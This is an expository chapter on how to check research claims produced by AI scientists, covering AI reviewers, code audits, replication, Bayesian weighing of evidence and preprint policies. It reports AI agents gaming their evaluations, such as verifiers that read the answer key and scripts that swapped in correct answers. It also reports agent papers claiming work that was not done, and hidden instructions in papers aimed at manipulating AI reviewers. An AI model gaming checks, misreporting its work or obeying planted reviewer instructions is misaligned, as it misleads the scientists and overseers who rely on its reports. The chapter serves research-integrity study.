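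Researchers who agree on a test may still disagree about what its result means. Supporters of two leading theories of consciousness registered conflicting predictions, and neutral laboratories tested them on 256 people. The results, published in 2025, contradicted important predictions of both theories, but few supporters seem to have abandoned their theory.

For a claim by an AI scientist, the developer would have to sign the agreement, because the system has no reputation to lose. For Anthropic's enzyme system, the company and a sceptical biologist could agree that removing the repeat array from the phage must change what the enzyme does if the short RNAs direct it, and that finding no change would count against that idea. This would take researchers much less time than an argument on social media.

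### A society of AI scientists

AI agents can also act as adversarial reviewers. *A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 preprint by Samuel Schmidgall, Rehaan Ahmad and 41 co-authors, reports the largest trial so far, in which 936 agents worked for twelve weeks under 35 human laboratories. People provided hardware, budgets and topics but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents wrote 936 studies, mostly experiments on small language models, and kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to output files. Maier (2026) gives a detailed account of the trial in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*.

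The agents were willing to find fault with their own work. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected a claim before publication. Only 22.6% of all studies reported that their main hypothesis was supported, a much lower share than in most human journals.

In the last week, one laboratory's agents founded the *Journal of Agent Research*. It handled 1,408 reviews at a total cost of $52.65, or less than four cents each. The referees read only the text of a paper. When they stopped because the money had run out, the agent that served as editor read the code of three waiting submissions instead. Within 15 minutes it had found a gap between code and claim in all three:

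- A program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key.
- A prompt gave the model the very functions it was supposed to discover.
- A script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

A hundred seconds after the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission, found leaked answers in it and withdrew it. Without the leak, the study's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

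Three submissions are too few to establish how often such gaps occur, but any of them would have been hard to see from the text. A test of the journal's referees also suggests that such problems are hard to judge from the text. The referees received 16 flawed drafts and a corrected version of each, in which the authors openly stated the limitation. They caught the flaw in 11 of the drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the corrected versions. The objection was therefore only 1.1 times as likely for a flawed draft as for a corrected one, which would raise a 50% chance that a paper hides such a flaw to 52%. The referees often found the weak point in the research but couldn't tell whether the authors had dealt with it honestly.

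In the most useful experiment, a guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the deposited data.

| Referee's rating of the criticism | Criticisms run as code | Headline conclusion overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 156 | 77 (49%) |
| Minor | 120 | 24 (20%) |

The ratings were somewhat informative, since major criticisms were about two and a half times as likely to matter as minor ones. But anyone who believed the referees would have rejected a conclusion that survived the test in half of the major cases and missed a fatal problem in a fifth of the minor ones. The 49% isn't the share of papers that were wrong, because several criticisms can concern the same paper.

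Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reported that the study found agents do more rigorous research than people but introduce far fewer new concepts. The evidence for both claims is weaker than this summary suggests. To assess rigour, two Gemini models compared 202 agent papers with matched human preprints and scored the agents' work about two points higher on a ten-point scale. The whole advantage came from the first laboratory, which had a structured system for replication. The judges also read only text, and Maier reports that all 21 text-only judges in a separate check failed a simple comparison with papers whose words had been scrambled.

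The researchers compared 125 agent studies with 166 human papers on continual learning, the problem of teaching a model new things without it forgetting old ones. A new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem appeared in 90% of the human papers and 20% of the agents' studies. But the human papers had all been accepted at major conferences, whereas nobody had picked out the best of the agents' studies.

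The agents were weakest at interpretation. Of 552 abstracts that reported a null result, 68% treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that there was none. Agents also plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded server as a "collapse" of self-improvement. A reviewer who recomputed that plot from the output files would have got the same result.

### What AI reviewers make of a finished paper

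A year earlier, the Agents4Science conference had tested AI reviewers from three companies. The organisers' report, Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, describes 253 complete submissions, all with an AI as the main author. All three reviewers scored every paper from 1 to 6. Human experts, who did not see the AI reviews, then scored the 79 papers with the highest averages, and the organisers accepted 48.

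| AI reviewer | Average score for all papers | Average distance from the human expert's score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

The organisers had tuned the instructions on older conference papers so that the AI scores would follow human ones, but Gemini was still off by more than half the scale's range. It called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that the paper showed only positive results. All three models are old now. The figures also can't show how many good papers the AI reviewers rejected, because no human expert scored the other 174.

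The AI reviewers caught mistakes such as a number that differed between the text and a table, or an abstract that named a different gene from the results. They were less helpful in judging whether a paper mattered. In Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents’ ability to do science*, the astrophysicist Risa Wechsler, one of the human reviewers, said the papers she saw were technically correct but "neither interesting nor important".

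Dishonest authors can exploit AI reviewers. Researchers have shown that entirely fabricated papers can pass AI review, which isn't surprising when the reviewer sees only the text. Some authors also address the reviewer directly. Bianchi and colleagues found attempts to manipulate the AI reviewers in two submissions, and *No. 036* of the newsletter The Hallway Track (Torres, 2026) mentions hidden instructions in the figures of published papers. An AI referee's recommendation can also depend heavily on which model a journal uses. According to *No. 032* (Torres, 2026), one preprint found that recommendations varied by a factor of six across models that had read the same papers.

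### Reviewers with access to the code

Reviewers find far more when they can compare a paper with its files. *Into the Unknown* (2026) graded 135 papers that nine agents had written on open research problems, one per agent for each of 15 starting papers. None passed every check. In 90 of them, the paper didn't match its code. In 85, reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not completed.

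The mismatches were mostly small. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which appears to analyse the same set of submissions, gives the example of a paper that claims ten runs with different random seeds when the agent did nine. Another paper describes a model term that the final simulation never used. Almost none of the failures came from values that an agent had typed directly into the code. GPT-6 Astra never failed the criterion that compares paper and code, Claude Opus 5.5 failed it 28% of the time, and six of the nine agents failed it 56% to 84% of the time.

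A grader this strict would presumably fail many human papers as well. When *Into the Unknown* relaxed the grading to accept nearly complete work, 53% of GPT-6 Astra's submissions and 27% of Claude Opus 5.5's passed. An adversarial reviewer therefore needs to separate discrepancies that change the main conclusion, such as an answer key in the verifier, from those that rarely do, such as using nine seeds instead of ten.

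*Beyond the Text* (2026), which describes a system for checking claims against code, warns that a paper and its code can be consistent and still contain flawed assumptions or a badly designed experiment. A test of AI auditors in *ScientistCrew* (2026) showed a similar limit. The researchers planted citations to the wrong paper and claims broader than their evidence, and the auditors caught every one, with few false alarms. But when two people read five finished papers, they objected to some sentences. The auditor had passed these because each was linked to an entry in the project's list of claims, and the data supported that entry. The perfect score therefore applies only to the kinds of mistakes the researchers thought to plant.

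### Experts who know the question

A specialist who has spent months on the same question should be much harder to fool than a conference referee. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues used such specialists to test AI agents. They chose two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but were not yet public, and gave each paper's research question to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing time for experiments, and couldn't look up the answer. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper.

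They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering and started with hypotheses much like the authors' own, but they dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. In one project, the agent had to find a way for a model to detect that its data had changed. It tried a few signals from inside the model, found they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal was useful. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "'proof by example' fallacy".

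The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the same questions, so they may have been too harsh. The sample was also only two papers, and newer models have appeared since. But a second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had nearly all the same problems. The researchers found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments, so work that the experts considered worthless as an answer to the question would have passed an audit of the records.

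The same agents had asked AI reviewers for criticism throughout. An AI that saw only the finished PDF and a review form never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the points that the experts later did. However, it listed between 9 and 20 weaknesses each time, whereas the experts listed seven and five. It mixed fatal flaws with minor ones, and the agents responded to all of them by adding caveats and narrowing claims. They also gave too much weight to a lenient outside reviewing tool that had recommended acceptance. Since both papers were bad, these reviews don't show whether the stricter AI reviewer could recognise a good paper or would have rejected any paper.

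Even people find it harder to judge a research plan than a finished paper. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers scored proposals that Claude had written, discussed them in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same problem matched a colleague's only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion didn't improve overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards, but agreement was 68% among researchers who then said they were strongly confident. Discussion apparently helped mainly by teaching some researchers when to be confident.

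From those confident judgments, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs with a clear gap in score. They estimate that another researcher would agree with these judgments 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and most others were close to chance. Some models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when the order of the two proposals was reversed. Fable 5's agreement rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at maximum effort.

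With 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so the differences between models mean little. A reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and that the models couldn't search the web. The labels record what experts prefer, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked.

AI models do much better when an experiment can prove them right or wrong. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of experiments on eight machine-learning problems while a separate agent wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the best human attempts and needed less than half as much compute to reach the same result. So an AI reviewer may well be better at designing an experiment that could refute a claim than at judging the claim from the text.

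### Several reviewers with one blind spot

Adding more AI reviewers helps only if they miss different flaws. Suppose each reviewer misses 30% of serious flaws. If their misses are independent, three reviewers would all miss the same flaw just 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). Now suppose all three run on one model, which cannot recognise 20% of serious flaws and misses 12.5% of the others by chance. Each reviewer still misses 30%, but even if the chance misses are independent, all three would miss the same flaw about 20% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³).

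| Reviewers | Flaws that all of them miss |
|---|---|
| One | 30% |
| Three independent reviewers | 2.7% |
| Three copies of one model | 20% |
| A hundred copies of one model | 20% |
| Three copies plus one independent reviewer | 6% |

These numbers are invented, but real projects have had this problem. About two-thirds of the agents in the society ran on Claude models, and Maier reports that agents from the same model family shared blind spots. In a protein-design competition, one team used a separate agent as the reviewer. Torres writes that this helped but didn't guarantee correct results, because the agents shared assumptions. Nobody has measured precisely how many of a model's blind spots its copies share.

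Models from different companies are not fully independent either. They learn from much of the same text and tend to propose similar hypotheses when given the same problem. If the scientific literature contains a mistake, all of them may have learned it. This is a particular problem for findings that contradict the consensus. Reviewers that have learned the consensus may all reject a correct result because it "conflicts with established knowledge", and their agreement would show only what the consensus is.

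People can share a blind spot too, as the French physicists who thought they saw N-rays did. Robert Wood was useful as a reviewer partly because he had not seen them.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

The best-supported remedy is to turn each serious criticism into a test and run it. The 276 scripts in the society's journal are direct evidence for this, because they showed which objections mattered. This method works only for criticisms that reviewers can test with existing code and data. POPPER applies the same idea to hypotheses, but neither approach can replace a new experiment.

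Using a reviewer from another model family is cheap and sensible, though there is less evidence for it. In the five runs that Fujimura reported, the research agent ran on an OpenAI model and the reviewer on Claude. The reviewer re-ran all five first drafts and found problems of interpretation in them, which the research agent then fixed. Fujimura had no comparison group with a reviewer from the same family, so the improvement may have come from the re-run rather than the change of model family. MoltJournal, a preprint server for AI agents that Torres describes, draws its reviewers from different families where possible and publishes every review and decision, so outsiders can check whether mixed panels catch more problems.

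It also helps to keep the author's opinion from the reviewer. In Fujimura's system, the model that criticised the research questions didn't see the agent's scores or its favourite, and the model's comments changed how the agent measured or compared things in every run. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) gives each auditing agent a fresh, read-only copy of the files, no internet access and no memory of earlier sessions, so the auditor can't look up the published answer or repair the work it is judging.

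Anyone planning to rely on an AI reviewer should first measure how often it misses real flaws and how often it objects to sound work. The agent journal's test is a good model because it used both flawed drafts and corrected versions of the same papers. Without the corrected versions, a reviewer that objects to everything would catch all 16 flawed drafts and look excellent. Planted flaws should also include bad experimental designs and unsupported interpretations, because wrong citations and altered numbers are the easiest to catch.

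When a claim would overturn a field, at least one reviewer should be a person who has worked on the exact question and has some reason to hope the claim is false. Impagliazzo and Paturi, who are studying the refutation of their own hypothesis, fit this description unusually well. Such a person may be biased, as Kirgis and colleagues' reviewers may have been. To counter bias, the expert should have to name one decisive objection and a test for it, as in an adversarial collaboration, and someone else should run the test. An AI agent can do much of the preparation, such as searching for the weakest step or writing the script. The expert should still choose which of the agent's 20 objections deserves the expensive experiment, at least while even the best model does only slightly better than chance on TASTE.

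## Combining the evidence into a verdict

After investigating a finding, a reader may have a well-written manuscript, a list of reviewers' objections and a replication result that may conflict with one another. How much each should count depends on how it tends to fail.

| | Surface traits | Adversarial review | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | A few minutes of reading | Cents for an AI that reads the text, days of work for an expert | Tens of dollars in computing, often millions for a trial |
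| Delay | Minutes | An hour to several weeks | Hours in computing, years with patients |
| Usual error | Accepting a polished mistake, or dismissing an outsider | Dismissing sound work, because reviewers nearly always find something | Dismissing a true claim if the study is small, or accepting a false one if it repeats the original flaw |
| How easily an AI scientist could pass without being right | Very easily | Fairly easily if reviewers see only the text, much less so if they run tests on the files | With difficulty, unless the replication shares the original flaw |
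| Claims it suits | Any claim, but only to decide what to read first | Arguments, analyses and interpretations | Observations about the physical world or about how software performs |

Audits and reanalyses usually take more work than a quick look and less than a replication. A theorem with a faithful Lean proof needs hardly any of these checks. Cory-Wright points out in *Science’s biggest AI challenge isn’t discovery* that no single method can verify claims in every field, so the mix of checks has to change with the subject.

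### Why the cheap checks come first

Suppose an audit costs $1,000 and stops 30% of claims, while a replication costs $100,000 and stops 60%. Running the audit first costs $71,000 per claim on average, because 30% of claims never reach the replication. Running the replication first costs $100,400. In general, the cheapest order starts with the check that has the lowest ratio of cost to share of claims stopped.

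This rule counts every stopped claim as a saving, even if the claim was true. The AI referees cost four cents each, but they objected to 10 of 16 corrected drafts, so they would have stopped a lot of sound work. A cheap check should therefore be allowed to end the process only if it rarely rejects true claims.

A few problems are serious enough to stop the process immediately, such as a theorem that contradicts a known algorithm, an experiment on a dataset that doesn't exist, or a Lean file that proves something other than the claim. The producer can fix the problem and start again, but nobody else should spend money on the finding until then. An invented reference or a missing log weakens the other evidence, but the checking can continue.

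It also makes sense to stop when no affordable check could change what anyone does.

### An invented example: a standard drug that may do harm

This example and its numbers are invented. An AI scientist searches the records of 200,000 heart-attack patients and reports that a drug most hospitals give them raises the share who die within a year from 10% to 11%. Doctors believe the drug saves lives because trials found a benefit years ago. The observation is that patients who took the drug died more often, and the interpretation is that the drug caused the extra deaths. The probabilities below are for the interpretation.

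Suppose later trials of 100 standard drugs with similar support showed that two did more harm than good. The starting probability is then 2%, or odds of 2 to 98.

| Check and result | Chance of this result if the drug does harm | Chance if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | Probability of harm afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 2% |
| The manuscript is clear and well formatted | 95% | 95% | 1 | 2% |
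| The AI scientist found significantly more deaths | 80% | 32% | 2.5 | 5% |
| An audit found no faults | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 7% |
| A reanalysis agreed | 60% | 20% | 3 | 19% |
| The claim survived an expert's main objection | 80% | 40% | 2 | 31% |
| A replication in another country's records succeeded | 80% | 20% | 4 | 65% |
| A randomised trial found harm | 90% | 5% | 18 | 97% |

Each percentage assumes that the claim has already passed the checks above it. The reasons for the numbers are as follows.

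- **Original result.** Chance alone would produce a false positive 5% of the time. The other 27 points are for bugs, selective reporting and, above all, the possibility that doctors give the drug to sicker patients.
- **Audit.** The code ran, and the log listed three analyses, all of which appeared in the paper. A harmless drug would still pass 60% of the time, because an audit can't detect that sicker patients got the drug.
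- **Reanalysis.** The effect had the same direction in 44 of 48 specifications. Patients who took the drug had also not spent more time in hospital the year before, as one would expect if they had been sicker. A real effect could easily fail a test this strict in messy records, hence only 60%.
- **Expert's objection.** A cardiologist who prescribes the drug suspected that the hospitals using it most also record deaths more completely. Somebody else checked this against a national death register, and the effect remained. A good expert may still pick the wrong objection, so the ratio is only 2.
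- **Replication in records.** A separate team wrote its own code and agreed beforehand on what would count as success.
- **Trial.** Random assignment removes the problem of sicker patients. Detecting a rise from 10% to 11% nine times out of ten takes about 40,000 patients.

Before the trial, the verdict was that the drug was more likely harmful than not, with a 65% probability of harm. If the trial had found no harm, that probability would have fallen to 16%. It would have stayed above zero because the trial misses real harm one time in ten.

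### When two checks share a flaw

The replication in another country's records should get a ratio of 4 only if it could have revealed the original mistake. Suppose neither country records how frail patients are, and doctors in both tend to give the drug to frail people. The second study would then find more deaths among patients who took the drug even if it were harmless.

The right question for each new check is how often a false claim would pass it *after passing the earlier ones*. Say that if the drug is harmless, there is a 75% chance that frailty is the reason the claim got this far. In that case the second study would also succeed 80% of the time, and otherwise 20% of the time. A harmless drug would therefore pass in

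0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 65%

of cases. The likelihood ratio is 0.80 / 0.65, or about 1.2, and the probability of harm rises from 31% to only 36%.

A missing run log affects a different part of the calculation, because nobody can count the attempts and the reported result may be the best of many. An agent with enough attempts would almost certainly find a significant result if the drug were harmful, and perhaps 80% of the time if it were not. This gives a likelihood ratio of 1.25, which replaces both the 2.5 for the original result and the 1.5 for the audit.

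| Version of the example | Probability before the trial | After a trial that finds harm |
|---|---|---|
| Log available, no shared flaw | 65% | 97% |
| The two sets of records share a flaw | 36% | 91% |
| Run log missing | 38% | 92% |
| Both problems | 16% | 77% |

The trial helps so much in every version because it doesn't depend on how doctors chose their patients or on what the agent tried.

People often can't estimate a number like the 75%. A simpler method is to group checks that share something, such as data, an AI model, an instrument or a missing measurement, and count each group as roughly one piece of evidence. This is slightly too harsh, because each check in a group usually adds something, but it is much safer than counting five runs of one model as five independent pieces of evidence.

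### Uncertainty in the ratios themselves

The ratio of 3 for the reanalysis is an estimate. Suppose each of the five ratios between the manuscript and the trial could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, and the starting probability could be anywhere from 1% to 4%.

If all these errors point the same way, the 65% could be as low as 11% or as high as 97%. If they are independent, some of them will cancel out. Errors in numbers that are multiplied together combine on a logarithmic scale, so one adds the squares of the factors' logarithms and takes the square root, which gives the logarithm of the combined factor. That factor is about 3.1 instead of 15, and the range is 37% to 85%. Reporting this range is more honest than reporting 65% alone, and the decision may be the same at both ends.

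Very large ratios need more care, because moderate doubt about whether a check works can remove most of its apparent strength. Suppose a reviewer thinks a check is equally likely to pass 1% or 20% of false claims. If true claims pass 80% of the time, the ratio is either 80 or 4. The reviewer should average the two pass rates, which gives 10.5% and a ratio of about 7.6, rather than average the two ratios, which gives 42.

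All these numbers are guesses, and multiplying guesses can produce false precision, so the 65% is too rough to quote to a decimal place. But the calculation shows which guess matters. In the example, finding out how frail the patients were would be more useful than arguing about the starting probability.

### From believing to acting

A hospital can believe that a drug is probably harmful and still be right to keep using it for now. The threshold for acting is still *A* / (*A* + *D*), where *A* is the loss from acting on a false claim and *D* is the loss from not acting on a true one, but *A* and *D* vary from one decision to another.

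Suppose the trial costs $20 million and discovering a real harm would prevent $200 million in damage. If the drug is harmless, running the trial wastes $20 million. If it is harmful, skipping the trial saves $20 million but gives up a 90% chance of preventing $200 million in damage, an expected net loss of $160 million. The trial is therefore worth running if the probability of harm is above 20 / (20 + 160), or about 11%. This ignores the small chance that the trial gives a misleading result. For the other decisions, we need only the ratio between the losses from the two possible mistakes.

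| Decision | Cost if the claim is false | Cost of not acting if it is true | Threshold | When the claim passes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the trial | $20 million | $160 million | 11% | After the reanalysis |
| Publish as an open question, with the data | 1 | 4 | 20% | After the expert's objection |
| Publish as a finding that the drug does harm | 1 | 1 | 50% | After the replication in records |
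| Stop giving the drug | 9 | 1 | 90% | After the trial |

Repeating the study in another country's records can still be worthwhile, even though the reanalysis had already brought the claim's probability to 19%, above the trial's threshold, because the result could change the decision to run the trial. Suppose the repeat costs $100,000. If it fails, the probability drops from 31% to 10%, just below the threshold, and nobody needs to run the trial. With these figures, the chance of avoiding a poor investment is worth about $900,000 on average. If a failure had left the probability at 15%, the trial would have gone ahead anyway and the repeat would have been pointless.

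Publishing has two thresholds because the wording of a finding affects how much damage it can do. Patients who read that a drug kills people may stop taking it without asking a doctor. Preprint servers take this kind of risk into account. openRxiv's *How we're approaching AI at bioRxiv and medRxiv* (2026), which covers the main servers for biology and medicine, says that some research is better shared after peer review than as a preprint.

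A trial also becomes harder to justify as belief that the drug is harmful grows, because some patients have to take it. At 65%, doctors might reasonably disagree about taking part, and the trial would need an independent board that could end it early. The best time to start one may be before most people are convinced.

### Verdict labels

The labels proposed here describe the state of the evidence and what people may reasonably do with it, because "true" and "false" are poor labels for a claim with a 36% chance of being true.

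| Label | When it applies | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked | Nobody independent has examined the claim | Reading it and doing cheap checks |
| Not supported | The evidence failed a check, but the claim could still be true | A better test, but not citing the claim as evidence |
| Open | The claim passed the cheap checks, but a specific objection remains | Publishing it as a question and funding the test that would answer the objection |
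| Supported | The claim passed an independent check that doesn't share its most likely flaw | Publishing it as a finding and building on it where a mistake would be cheap |
| Established | Checks with different weaknesses agree, and nobody has a serious untested objection | Changing treatment or using the claim as a premise |
| Refuted | Direct evidence shows that the claim is false | Ending the work and warning people who relied on it |

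People most often confuse the verdicts "not supported" and "refuted". Kosmos's claim about DNA-repair genes, which it based on four cell lines, is not supported, whereas the theorem in the SAT paper is refuted because an algorithm that does what the theorem rules out already existed.

One announcement can contain claims that need different labels. For Anthropic's enzyme system, the repeat array is supported, the idea that its RNAs direct the enzyme is still unchecked, and the claim that nobody had noticed the system before remains open until somebody compares the dates. In the invented example, the claim of harm is supported before the trial if the two sets of records are independent, but only open if they share the frailty problem.

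A label should come with a date, the checks behind it and the main reason for it. The reason matters most for rejected claims, because it determines what would justify reopening them. If reviewers rejected a proof because step 12 failed, a repaired step 12 is a good reason to look again. If a laboratory rejected an effect after a failed replication, good reasons to look again include evidence that the laboratory also misses known effects and new data from a different instrument. A longer manuscript, a more confident tone or approval from another copy of the same model is not a good reason to reopen a claim.

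Claims dismissed on surface traits alone should be the easiest to reopen, since nobody has examined them. Heegner's proof needed only one careful reader, and a record showing that nobody had read it carefully would have helped.

### When claims outnumber checkers

Most claims will never get seven checks. In September 2026, arXiv, the largest preprint server, received 40,363 papers, about twice as many as two years earlier. Not all of them involved AI, but spending one day auditing each would have taken about 1,900 people working full-time that month. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues consider this imbalance between producing and verifying discoveries the main limit on automated science.

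Volunteers have been doing most of the screening at arXiv. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that September's papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Since October 1, each person may submit at most two papers a month and have at most three under consideration at once. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools. Gault (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a fairly small share of authors take up much of the moderators' time with low-quality papers.

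Avasthi (2026), an advocate of preprints, objects that the cap applies to everyone even though a few people cause the problem. The cap counts only the person who submits, so a company that sells fake papers can rotate submitters, while a laboratory with three good papers has to wait. Rejected papers count too, which discourages people from submitting anything unusual. She would rather arXiv fast-track papers that come with their data, code and AI records, and automatically check whether the statistics can be recomputed.

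Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October. October is a day longer than September, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%. Nobody knows what the rate would have been without the cap, so these early numbers don't settle the argument. Avasthi's proposal seems better aimed at the problem, but a trail shows only that someone did the work. Two of the AI scientists that Luo and colleagues tested left complete files, even for runs on invented data.

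The producer of a claim should normally pay for checking it, because an unchecked claim takes little effort to produce and leaves the work of checking to volunteers. The money should go into a common fund that someone else distributes, since a checker hired by the producer has a reason to be lenient. A flat fee would have kept out Ramanujan, who was a clerk with little money. One solution is to make each person's first one or two claims a year free and charge for the rest, so that an outsider would pay nothing and a company with 700 manuscripts would pay a lot.

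Checkers can examine every claim that might change a treatment and a random sample of the rest. If 12 out of 100 randomly chosen claims are faulty, the rate for the whole collection they came from is probably between 7% and 20%. The sample should include papers that the screening rejected, because otherwise checkers can't tell how many true claims the screening discards.

Audits also deter careless authors, but only if the penalty is large. If auditors check 5% of claims and detect 78% of the faulty ones they check, an author who posts a faulty claim gets caught about 4% of the time. The penalty then has to be roughly 26 times as large as the author's gain from posting. A one-year ban may be that severe for a professor, but not for somebody who can return under another name.

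### What journals and preprint servers require

arXiv introduced such a ban in May 2026, for authors who submit AI output without checking it. According to CERN Courier (2026), the threshold is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as references to papers that don't exist or instructions that the model left in the text. The research-integrity campaigner Anna Abalkina welcomed the ban in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* because science has many rules but few ways to enforce them. The threshold protects innocent authors, but it catches carelessness rather than error. An AI scientist that looks up its references can be wrong about everything else and never meet it.

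bioRxiv and medRxiv have not yet had a comparable flood. They require every author to be a verifiable human being with an affiliation to an organisation that can deal with allegations of misconduct. That makes it harder to return under another name, but it would also have been awkward for Heegner. Authors may use AI as long as they review the work and contribute to its interpretation, and openRxiv reserves the right to decline papers whose conclusions come entirely from a model.

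Journals mostly ask for disclosure. *Update to the AJPS AI Policy for Authors* (Reiter and Berinsky, 2026) requires authors at the *American Journal of Political Science* to report AI used in the research as well as in the writing, and to describe what it was used for. The American Physical Society's updated policy, as summarised by Knowledgespeak, also asks for the methods of verification, which are more useful to someone judging the claim. The JAMA Network's guidance for its medical journals, revised in August, prohibits some uses of AI and holds authors responsible for the accuracy of everything they submit, according to NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026). Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, similarly argues that people should supervise the agents, disclose what the agents did and answer questions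 about the results.

It isn't clear how well disclosure works. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues cite analyses which found that journals' policies had done little to reduce undisclosed AI writing. Honest authors can also disclose the wrong thing. In *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, Trattner (2026) points out that journals ask whether researchers used AI but not which choices it shaped, and recommends that researchers keep a short record during the work. In the invented example, losing the log of every analysis lowered the probability from 65% to 38%, and a disclosure such as "We used AI for data analysis" would have reversed almost none of that drop.

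Opinions differ on whether disclosure should be compulsory. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences to require detailed statements. GenRxiv, an archive for AI-generated research, asks authors only to confirm that they have checked the work for accuracy, on the grounds that they are equally responsible for it however they produced it. That rule is reasonable for assigning blame, but it gives readers no way to estimate how many analyses were run before the one in the paper.

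### Whether producers should have to try to refute their own claims

Fa and Culjak want journals to require more for claims that rest on data analysis by agents, without a new experiment. A result would be incomplete until it included the producer's best attempt to disprove it. Authors would also submit an analysis that others can run, and reviewers would use agents to try to refute the main claim.

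The best argument for this requirement is that AI agents make it much faster to check results. Scientists always knew that they should look for ways their results could fail, but each extra check took time that they could have spent on another paper. An agent that can produce an analysis with little time or effort can produce a serious attack on it just as easily, so lack of time is no longer a good excuse. The requirement would also move some of the work from volunteers to the people who profit from the claim.

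The main objection to a compulsory section on attempted refutations is that producers would choose tests they expect to pass. Suppose true claims always survive, and the producer's own test exposes only 10% of false ones. Survival then has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1, so it barely raises the odds that the claim is true. If an independent critic picks a test that exposes 60% of false claims, the ratio is 2.5. Without such a critic, the section could easily become another surface trait, filled with weak tests that look rigorous and take reviewers longer to read.

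Fa and Culjak also accept that a reanalysis can't replace an experiment. They demonstrate their proposal once, with the two agents that analysed vitamin D and depression, but don't test whether the requirement improves what journals publish. A journal could test this by applying the requirement to a random half of its submissions and having outsiders audit a sample from each half.

On balance, the requirement seems worthwhile if someone other than the producer chooses the test. The producer would supply the files, name in advance a result that would count against the claim, and pay for the computing. An independent critic would then decide what to run. For a claim about a heart drug, the critic might search for records that include frailty. An explicit counterexample in algebra would need no further test, because anyone who doubts it can do the calculation.
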